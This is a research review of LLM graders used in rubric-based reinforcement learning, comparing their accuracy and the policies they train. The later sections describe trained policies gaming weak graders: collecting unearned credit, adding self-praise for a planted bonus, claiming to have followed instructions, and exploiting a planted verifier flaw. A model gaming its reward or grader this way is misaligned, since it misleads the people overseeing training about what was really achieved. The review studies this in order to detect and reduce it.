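Which mistake is more common depends on the grader and the domain. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 is strict and often treats optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini-3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlook missing steps. GPT-5.4 is more lenient on reports. On average, the three graders' errors overlap by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding trajectories. Most of their mistakes are therefore on criteria that at least one of the others grades correctly, so a vote among different models should remove many of them. Repeated votes by the same grader also help, but nearly all the improvement comes from the first three to five,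 because more votes can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

A stricter prompt is a cheaper remedy than a stronger grader, but there is little evidence that it works. In a test on a fifth of the benchmark, telling graders to credit a criterion only when it was explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six graders tested, by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker graders are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi's drop doesn't fit that well. A fifth of the coding set also contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by nearly 2 points.

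### Two graders of nearly equal size

Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, are almost the same size. On reports, Llama-3.1-8B scores 51.6, barely better than guessing, while Qwen3.5-9B scores 88.1. This 36.5-point gap is far larger than any difference between sizes within the Qwen3.5 family.

The gap may not come only from Qwen3.5-9B being a newer generation, because the test conditions also differed. Qwen3.5-9B reasoned at length before each verdict, and Llama-3.1-8B did not. The team also replaced answers it couldn't parse with random ones, which pulls the score of a grader with poor formatting towards 50. Llama scored 10 points higher on the coding trajectories than on the reports, even though the trajectories are seven times as long, so something other than reading ability may have held it back on the reports. Two graders of similar size can therefore get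 very different scores, but this comparison can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of reasoning before the verdict.

### Whether explicit criteria close the gap

A rubric might help a small grader more than a large one, since the large one is already better at identifying what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The experiment used 3,027 medical prompts, each with an answer approved by clinicians. OpenAI's o3 wrote a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle error. Graders of different sizes then rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Alignment with human preference was measured as the share of pairs in which the approved answer received the higher rating. The rubric raised this share for every grader, but most for the smaller ones, which narrowed their gap to the larger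 ones.

Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less, so the grader probably benefits partly from the knowledge in the rubric, and not only from its checklist structure.

The other test was a set of training runs. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B each time, and the grader rated each response either directly or with the rubric in view (implicit aggregation). These are the scores of the resulting policies:

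| Training grader | With rubric | Direct rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 0.262 | 0.254 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.001 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.047 |

The 7B grader gains most from a rubric, and with one it trains a better policy than the 14B and 32B graders do. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small graders most and make results more consistent across sizes, but that conclusion depends heavily on the 7B result. The 14B grader gains almost nothing, and GPT-4o-mini gains more than either of the larger Qwen models. Scores range over 0.029 with rubrics and 0.034 without, so rubrics barely improve consistency. Without the 7B grader, direct ratings are more consistent, with a range of only 0.005. The table has no error bars or repeated runs, so one unlucky run with the 7B grader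 and direct ratings could have produced the whole pattern.

Their explanation is that a rubric breaks the evaluation into simple yes-or-no criteria. But in these runs the grader gave one overall rating, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small grader can judge each criterion correctly.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. In its system, OpenRS, the grader sees two responses, lists the differences between them, writes weighted criteria that suit those differences, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then adds up the scores. The system runs every comparison in both orders and accepts a winner only if the two results agree.

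On two benchmarks of response pairs, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, an 8B grader nearly matches one with 235 billion parameters (92.4 against 93.0, and 89.5 against 91.6). RewardBench 2 is less forgiving, since the good response has to beat every one of several bad ones. These are the results by category:

| Category | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92.9 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
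| Safety | 88.5 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| Equally good answers | 83.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Factuality | 80.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Focus (relevance to the question) | 54.2 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 26.9 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 73.5 |

The 8B grader does as well as the others on math and reasonably well on safety, but it picks the right response only about a quarter of the time on precise instruction following. Jia and colleagues attribute its lower overall score mainly to this category, though it also trails the 235B grader by 33 points on focus and 17 on factuality.

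The figures for the 8B grader contain an error, however. For every other grader, the overall score equals the plain average of the six categories. The 8B grader's categories average 71.1, but its published overall score is 75.1. If only one category score is wrong, it should be about 24 points higher. It may be the 26.9% for precise instruction following, because the paper also gives 26.9% as the share of RewardBench 2 comparisons that the 8B grader left undecided. The corrected score would be about 51, still 23 points below the 235B grader's but close to those of the 30B and 120B graders, so the sharp drop at 8B may not be real.

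OpenRS also lets us compare explicit criteria with a learned score in models of the same size. Skywork-Reward-V2 starts from the same Qwen3-8B model, but its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs to output a single number. The untrained 8B grader with explicit criteria beats it on math, 92.9 to 77.0, but loses on precise instruction following, 26.9 to 49.1, and on focus, 54.2 to 96.4. Correcting the error might remove one of the untrained grader's two losses, but probably not both.

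In these comparisons between responses, the grader writes its own criteria, so a small grader could fail by writing poor criteria as well as by applying them badly. Still, the weakness in judging instruction following is informative, because an instruction can be clear but hard to check. To apply a 200-word limit, for example, the grader has to count the words, and a clear criterion doesn't make a small grader better at counting.

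### Graders that run code

A grader can use a program to check criteria that require counting. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a 4B grader that can write and run up to three short Python programs before it gives its verdicts. The grader selects which criteria need a program. Word limits, forbidden terms and required formats are the obvious cases, because they can be checked directly against the text of the response. For criteria about relevance or the quality of an argument, the grader relies on reading.

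One test prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The first response has 16 and the second has 13. ReVeR counted the p's with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an 8B grader that compares responses by reading them, had nearly the same criterion but preferred the second response in all six comparisons. When the responses were shown in one order, its output stated that only the second had enough p's.

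The wider results follow the same pattern. The first column uses pairs of responses to IFEval instructions, which have requirements that a program can check. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the grader preferred the right response.

| Grader | IFEval pairs | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | RewardBench 2, focus | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with Python, untrained | 70.7 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
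| ReVeR, 4B with Python | 81.4 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReVeR's teacher | 82.2 | 53.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B, reading only | 70.8 | 41.9 | 89.4 | 60.9 |
| RRM, 32B, reading only | 60.2 | 34.4 | 83.6 | 69.5 |

The 4B grader is well ahead of the 8B and 32B readers on instructions that a program can check, and within 2 points of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger model whose verdicts it learned to imitate. But it is 10 points behind both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 32B reader on questions of knowledge. The grader can gather evidence about a response by running code, but it can't establish that way whether a claim about medicine or physics is true. For that it would need a search tool or a rubric that includes the answer.

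Access to Python is not enough by itself, since the untrained 4B model had the same tool and scored 27.7 on precise instructions. Training taught ReVeR to write better criteria as well as to use the tool. Liu and Wang did not run the trained grader without Python, so its lead over the readers can't be credited to the tool alone.

The choice of grader also affected the policies. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from several graders and tested the results on IFEval. Averaged over its four accuracy measures, the policy scored 77.0 before training, 81.1 after training with ReVeR and 73.8 after training with Rubric-ARM. After training with Rubric-ARM, 56 of the policy's 541 responses ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Such a claim may influence a grader that only reads the response, but it has no effect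 on a word count. Graders without tools don't always lead to this behaviour. Training with Rubric-RM, another 8B grader without tools, raised the score to 80.0, and only one response made such a claim.

Programs might also help with the tools criteria in RuVerBench, where mid-sized graders do so badly. A short script could list every tool call in a trajectory, so the grader wouldn't have to find them in 49,400 tokens of text. The grader would still have to judge whether each call was appropriate. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Liu and Wang tested this approach.

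## Policies trained with graders of different strength

To see how a grader's strength affects the policy, a team has to train the same starting policy with different graders, keep the prompts, rubrics and training settings fixed, and score every resulting policy with the same evaluator. When Gunjal and colleagues did this, the policy trained with their 7B grader was better than those trained with their 14B and 32B graders.

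Four later experiments also disagree. In two of them, stronger graders trained clearly better policies. In the other two, grader strength made no difference or the ranking of the policies didn't follow it. Much of the disagreement comes from which graders each team included. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Where a stronger grader trains a better policy

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria as rubrics. The training method, RuscaRL, also shows the policy some of the criteria as hints early in training and then withdraws them. The researchers ran the training once with each of five graders. GPT-4.1 then scored the resulting policies on 500 other HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. The researchers also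 compared each grader's verdicts with those of experts on 940 criteria.

| Training grader | Kappa with experts | Policy on HealthBench | Policy on LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

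Replacing the 7B grader with Qwen3-32B raised the trained policy's HealthBench score by 11 points, but a grader seven times as large as Qwen3-32B added only 0.2 more. The weakest grader, which is the same model as the untrained policy, still produced two-thirds of the improvement that the best graders did.

For graders in the middle of the table, agreement with experts predicts policy scores poorly. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B have the same kappa, but the policies trained with them are 7.7 points apart on HealthBench. The choice of 500 test conversations would change a score by only about 1.5 points, so it can't explain the gap. Active parameters can't explain it either, since Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion per token and GPT-OSS-120B only about 5 billion. Leniency is a possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B marked a great many unmet criteria as met, though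 its kappa of 0.74 here suggests a milder problem.

Using Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of Qwen3-32B as the grader lowered the score by 7.5 points, a loss that Zhou and colleagues describe as slight. It is larger than the gain from their method, which adds hints and raised the HealthBench score by 4.4 points, from 52.0 to 56.4, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

Grader strength also mattered in image generation. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Phi3-3.8B, a language model adapted to produce images. The grader checks each image against ten criteria written for the prompt, such as the number of objects or their positions, and the reward is the share it marks as met. The team tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read images, and OpenAI's o4-mini as graders. They scored the policies on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image matches the prompt.

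| Training grader | Overall | Counting | Position | Colours of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.2 | 45.6 | 72.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.1 | 45.6 | 78.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.2 | 56.9 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 84.7 | 61.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 |

Grader strength most clearly affected counting. Training with the 3B grader left the policy's counting score unchanged, and each stronger grader raised it further. The score comes from 320 images, so chance could shift it by about 3 points, far less than the 11-point gap between the policies trained with the 3B and 32B graders. On position, the policy trained with the 3B grader scored slightly higher than the one trained with the 32B grader. A small grader can apparently judge whether a dog is left of a chair but can't reliably count seven dogs. Small text graders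 have similar trouble counting words.

The overall gain from the 3B grader was a third of the gain from o4-mini. Feng and colleagues also trained the policy with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt and needs no rubric. That policy scored 80.9. The rubric was therefore worth using only with a grader of at least 32B.

The lead of o4-mini is harder to interpret than the differences within the Qwen family. In the standard set-up, o4-mini also writes the criteria, which may help it apply them. It also reasons before it answers, and OpenAI hasn't published its size. The three Qwen graders give a cleaner comparison of size, with a difference of 2.1 points overall between 3B and 32B.

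### Where strength hardly matters or the order changes

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-32B policy to follow instructions, with Qwen3-235B as the grader. The policy's quality stayed essentially the same when they replaced the grader with a 32B open model. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that going from a 32B to a 235B grader added 0.2 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other. Their scores fell with graders weaker than Qwen3-32B, but *QUBRIC* describes no grader that weak.

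Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They try to write criteria that contain everything the grader needs to know. If a criterion only requires that the response "provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing", the grader has to work out what is accurate. When the criterion includes the fact that water expands because of hydrogen bonding, the grader only has to find that statement in the response.

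To check this, they compared four graders' verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4. Average kappa was 0.72 on the self-contained criteria and 0.61 on the ones that relied on the grader's knowledge, and all four showed the same pattern. But only 59 of the 5,386 criteria relied on the grader's knowledge, and none of the four graders was small. The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require training policies with a small grader on both kinds of criteria.

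Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found larger differences between graders, but no clear relation to grader strength. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini, also one of the five training graders, scored the policies on the English part of HealthBench. The team also reports scores for some policies on 1,000 of these English conversations with a much tighter length limit.

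| Training grader | HealthBench, up to 8,192 tokens | HealthBench sample, up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 29.6 |

Under the looser limit, training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader produced the highest-scoring policy, although GPT-4o-mini was well behind GPT-OSS-120B in the accuracy tests of Mahmoud and colleagues. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored level with it. In a small check by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the least accurate of five graders, matching the human label on 75 of 100 verdicts. All 25 of its mistakes gave credit that wasn't earned. The check used separate verdicts on different tasks, so it doesn't show how well DeepSeek-V3.1 gives overall ratings in medicine. Still,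 the most accurate grader in one setting isn't necessarily the best one for training in another.

The tighter limit changes the ranking of the policies. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B falls from 32.2 to 20.8, below the untrained model, because 97% of its responses reach the limit. The policy trained with Gemini, which writes shorter responses, rises from last of these four to second. Some of the apparent difference in grader quality therefore comes from how much each grader encouraged long responses. Adding a length penalty while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised the score on the 1,000 conversations from 29.6 to 31.4, about the same as the scores of the policies trained with Gemini and DeepSeek.

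The ranking of graders also depends on the subject. Liu and colleagues trained another set of policies on science rubrics and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly the best grader in medicine, scored lowest at 34.5. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 40.0, and the one trained with the best single grader scored 40.6. These figures average five training runs, but the test used only half of the benchmark's 198 questions, so the gap between 34.5 and 40.6 is about six questions.

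### Why an accurate grader can teach little

An accuracy score counts every correct verdict equally, but a criterion that gets the same verdict for every response in a group gives GRPO no training signal. A grader can therefore be right about most criteria and still miss the few differences between responses that the policy could learn from.

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the policy writes four responses, A to D. All four meet criteria 1 and 2, and none meets criterion 5. A, B and C meet criterion 3, and only A meets criterion 4. The careful grader makes two mistakes in 20 verdicts, marking criterion 4 as unmet for A and criterion 3 as met for D. The harsh grader makes four mistakes because it marks criterion 1 as unmet for all four responses.

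| Response | True reward | Careful grader (90% accurate) | Harsh grader (80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The careful grader gives every response the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The harsh grader subtracts 0.2 from every reward. Its advantages are +1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for D, the same as the true rewards would give.

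A reward is saturated when nearly all responses to a prompt receive the same reward. This can happen because the grader makes mistakes, as it does here, or because the responses are equally good. Training depends on the grader's within-group resolution, which is how well it separates better from worse responses to the same prompt. A grader can have no within-group resolution and still appear accurate when its verdicts are pooled across many prompts, even if the accuracy measure corrects for guessing.

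Imagine that half of all criteria are easy, so that 90% of responses meet them, and half are hard, so that 10% do. A grader that ignores the response and marks every easy criterion as met and every hard one as unmet is right 90% of the time. Half of its verdicts are "met", as are half of the true ones, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and its kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.8$$

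That equals the highest kappa in the table by Zhou and colleagues, yet this grader gives all responses to a prompt the same reward. No real grader is this extreme, but one that relies partly on what responses usually contain would have some of the same weakness. This could be why Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B have equal kappas but train such different policies. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often each grader puts two responses to the same prompt in the right order, and how often it gives them the same reward.

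Even a perfect grader provides no signal on a criterion that every response meets or every response fails. If each response meets a criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same correct verdict is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each response succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains no successes is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, 17% when it is 0.2, and 66% when it is 0.05. Rare successes are informative, but when $p$ is 0.05 most groups contain none.

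In a real example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A language model rewrote the question to ask for the upper limit in a particular medical guideline, and the new rubric required the response to state that limit as 916 ng/dL. All four sampled responses failed this criterion, and none of the rubric's six criteria distinguished between them. The team's own method turned the question into a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a high test result. Ten of the 13 criteria for that version distinguished between the responses. For instance, two of the four responses said to rule out natural causes.

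The full method also keeps only questions and rubrics on which the untrained policy has a pass rate between 20% and 50%. Dropping this filter lowered the policy's score on difficult prompts in ArenaHard, a general benchmark, from 76.5 to 69.7. Replacing the system's 235B grader with a 32B one made essentially no difference. For a team that already has a reasonably good grader, choosing prompts and criteria on which responses differ may help more than using a stronger grader.

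The number of criteria matters too. With o4-mini as the grader, Feng and colleagues got an overall score of 78.7 using four criteria per prompt and 84.7 using ten. With four criteria, the strong grader therefore did no better than the 3B grader, which scored 79.1 in their comparison of graders. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine, where randomly removing half of the criteria lowered the HealthBench score by 8.3 points, slightly more than changing the grader from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-30B-A3B did. A short rubric produces more ties because fewer rewards are possible, but it also leaves out requirements. Neither experiment separates these effects.

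More distinct reward values don't necessarily help. Feng and colleagues also let o4-mini give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. That should break many ties, but the policy's overall score fell from 84.7 to 81.7. They argue that a clear pass or fail works better for criteria such as object counts. A graded score can differ between two images with the same wrong count, but the difference may be noise, and GRPO would still train on it.

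Training on useful verdicts can also fail to improve the policy. When Feng and colleagues trained a smaller image model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with o4-mini as the grader, its counting score fell from 25.0 to 24.7. They attribute the drop to o4-mini miscounting objects in poor images. But when they generated eight images per prompt with the untrained model and kept the four with the highest rubric scores from o4-mini, the counting score rose to 37.5. The verdicts therefore contained information about counts that didn't improve counting through training. Counting is only part of a ten-criterion reward, so the policy may have gained more by improving on other criteria.

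A weaker model can be the better grader for training if it separates responses well. Xie and colleagues trained a better policy with a classifier built on a 1.7B model than with an 8B grader.

### How far to trust the comparisons

If an evaluator is lenient in the same ways as one of the training graders, the policy trained with that grader gets an unfair advantage. The other policies may have learned tricks that the evaluator doesn't reward.

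This could have affected the medical result of Liu and colleagues, because GPT-4o-mini was the grader used to train the top policy and also scored all the policies. They therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, regrade the saved responses. The rankings stayed similar, so the shared grader is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini led the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 by only 0.1 points, and a very small bias in the scoring could have produced that lead.

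Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, and its developer, OpenAI, also made GPT-OSS-120B. If the evaluator shares some of that grader's tendencies, this might help explain why GPT-OSS-120B trained such a good policy despite a kappa of 0.74. Shared tendencies can't explain the 11-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, because neither comes from OpenAI. The image experiment avoids the problem because an object detector scored the policies, but GenEval covers only simple properties such as number, colour and position.

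Most of these experiments also lack repeated training runs. Feng and colleagues report one score per grader. Zhou and colleagues average three runs, but they label these as evaluation runs in their tables, so they may have trained only one policy per grader. Liu and colleagues repeated training for science, but for medicine they computed confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

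Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that scores could differ a lot between training runs by chance. They averaged the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek, and excluded responses from the update when the two disagreed by more than a set amount. The policy scored 31.4 when they excluded no responses, 27.3 when they excluded 2%, and 33.0 when they excluded 5%, which they took as the best setting. It is hard to see why excluding 2% would do so much harm when excluding 5% helps, so chance differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation. If so, chance can produce a gap of 5.7 points, which is more than the 4.3 points between the best and worst of the five graders in medicine. The ranking of the graders in medicine is therefore weak evidence about which one is best.

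The gaps at the low end of grader strength are more convincing. The 11-point gap between the 7B and 32B graders in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues is about twice that difference, and the scores on LLMEval-Med show the same pattern. In the image experiment, counting improved with every step up in grader strength. Both experiments included graders with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Liu and colleagues tested only much larger or commercial models, and Zhang and colleagues compared a 32B grader with a 235B one, so their results provide little evidence about what happens with a poor grader.

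All these scores also depend on when training stopped. The runs by Zhou and colleagues lasted about 350 steps. A policy needs time to learn the behaviors that a weak grader wrongly rewards, so a longer run could widen the gap between policies trained with weak and strong graders.

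## How policies exploit weak graders during training

A grader's accuracy on an untrained policy's responses can understate how much its errors will harm training. Training makes credited responses more common whether or not they deserve the credit, so the grader's errors in the policy's favour become more frequent.

A grader's accuracy can fall during training even if training doesn't favour the grader's errors in particular. For example, a rubric might have one criterion and its grader one blind spot. Before training, 10% of responses meet the criterion, 2% fail it in a way the grader misses, and the grader correctly rejects the other 88%, so its accuracy is 98%. If training then makes the first two groups more common in the same proportion until no rejected responses remain, the grader credits every response, but one in six fails the criterion. Its accuracy has fallen to 83%, although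 the grader itself hasn't changed.

The proportion can also get worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write $p$ for the share of responses that a fixed grader accepts and $q$ for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the grader never refuses a correct response, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. The reward depends only on $p$, so it can keep rising while correctness falls, which happens whenever

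$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change during training. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues also show that the growth can feed itself, because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

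They demonstrated an extreme case with a model of half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had planted the flaw and taught the model to use it beforehand, so the experiment shows how far exploitation can go, not how often it happens.

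A policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistake only if it sometimes writes responses that trigger the mistake. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore multiplies how often the policy writes responses with a given flaw by how often the grader accepts them. With 256 responses per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time produces about three undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that the grader always accepts but that appears in only one response in a thousand produces about one every four steps.

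Lyu and colleagues tested this on graders that compared mathematical answers with a known answer, without a rubric. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Across the core runs, the product separated exploited from unexploited flaws with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The grader's rate of accepting the flaw scored 0.937, but its overall accuracy scored only 0.379. Of two related graders, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The researchers had to add the flawed responses to the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never produced them on its own.

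### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation using full rubrics, without planting any flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs covering medicine and science, using the weak and strong graders from their accuracy test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and the training grader and the three panel models graded its answers.

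To find out what the policy was gaining credit for, the team looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. A made-up rubric with five criteria shows what counts:

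| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel models that credit it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 4 | unmet | met | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 | unmet | met | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 | unmet | met | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 2 | met | unmet | 0 of 3 |

Criteria 2, 3 and 4 are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only criterion 3, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. Criterion 1 is also unearned, but it doesn't count because the policy already had credit for it at step 100. Criterion 4 doesn't count either, even though only one of the three panel models accepts it, because the measure requires a unanimous rejection. This rule makes the measure cautious.

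The table below gives the rates from the four runs, in percent. The first column of figures is an estimate based on the accuracy test. In medicine, for example, GPT-4o-mini's false positives made up 10.3% of all verdicts. If 30% of criteria were truly met, its correct credits made up about 23% of verdicts, so 31% of its credits were unearned before training began.

| Run | Unearned share of credits, estimated from the accuracy test | Exploitation rate in training |
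|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 39, rising to 65 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 44 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 17 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The accuracy test gives a fair idea of what happened in training with the strong grader, but not with the weak one. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit from the weak grader was unearned, about twice what the test implied. The comparison is rough because the test used the panel's majority vote and counted all credits, not just new ones.

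A rising exploitation rate does not by itself show that the policy is collecting more unearned credit. Some verdicts change between checkpoints for no good reason, and once the policy stops improving, these changes may account for most of the new credits, which would raise the rate. However, the number of wrongly credited criteria also rose. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. In science, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stayed roughly flat.

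Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. Neither the conversations nor their rubrics came from the training data. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Training step | Policy trained with GPT-4o-mini | Policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 50 | 0.2445 | 0.2447 |
| 100 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
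| 200 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 300 | 0.2820 | 0.3173 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

The two policies have the same score at step 50 and are only a point apart on a 100-point scale at step 200. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini then declines, while the other improves until step 350 and roughly holds its score, leaving a final gap of nearly four points. A team that compared the graders after 50 steps would have concluded that the cheaper one was just as good.

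The policy trained with the weak grader still ends well above the untrained model, with about 60% of the improvement that the strong grader produced. Its score falls 0.015 from its peak, or 19% of what it had gained by then, though the paper reports a 25% loss. Measuring from the highest of ten scores also slightly exaggerates the decline. The difference between the two policies is better supported because it persists at every checkpoint from step 300 onwards, but each policy comes from a single training run.

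GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so these runs don't show which weakness caused the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated individual weaknesses by deliberately adding them to a grader. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric rewards from Qwen3.5-27B and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the reward with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged.

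In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and its reward excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 out of 100. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with one weakness added to the grading, a bonus for self-praise, lowered it to 36.1.

The time the policy took to exploit a bonus varied greatly. In instruction following, it was exploiting a bonus for certain words by step 116, but took until step 478 to exploit the one for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, whereas self-praise was more common in bad responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that accompanies good work becomes more common along with it, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. The order in which the policy exploited the features fits this explanation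 in both of their datasets, though each has only three features.

### What the policy gets undeserved credit for

The four runs of Mahmoud and colleagues produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that the whole panel refused. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training grader had gone wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. Sorting these sentences gave three types of error. The bicarbonate rubric from the start of this report can illustrate them:

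| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the calculation and the adjusted dose, but the response gives only the calculation. |
| The grader fills in something that the response leaves unstated | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of why the first correction is partial. The response recommends a partial correction without explaining it. |
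| The response is on the right topic but not specific enough | 29.4% | The criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours. The response recommends a cautious dose of bicarbonate. |

In nearly a third of all cases, the criterion joins two requirements with "and", and the grader credits a response that satisfies only one of them. This happened even though the grading template prohibited it. Splitting such criteria in two might help more, because each half would get its own verdict, but the team didn't test this.

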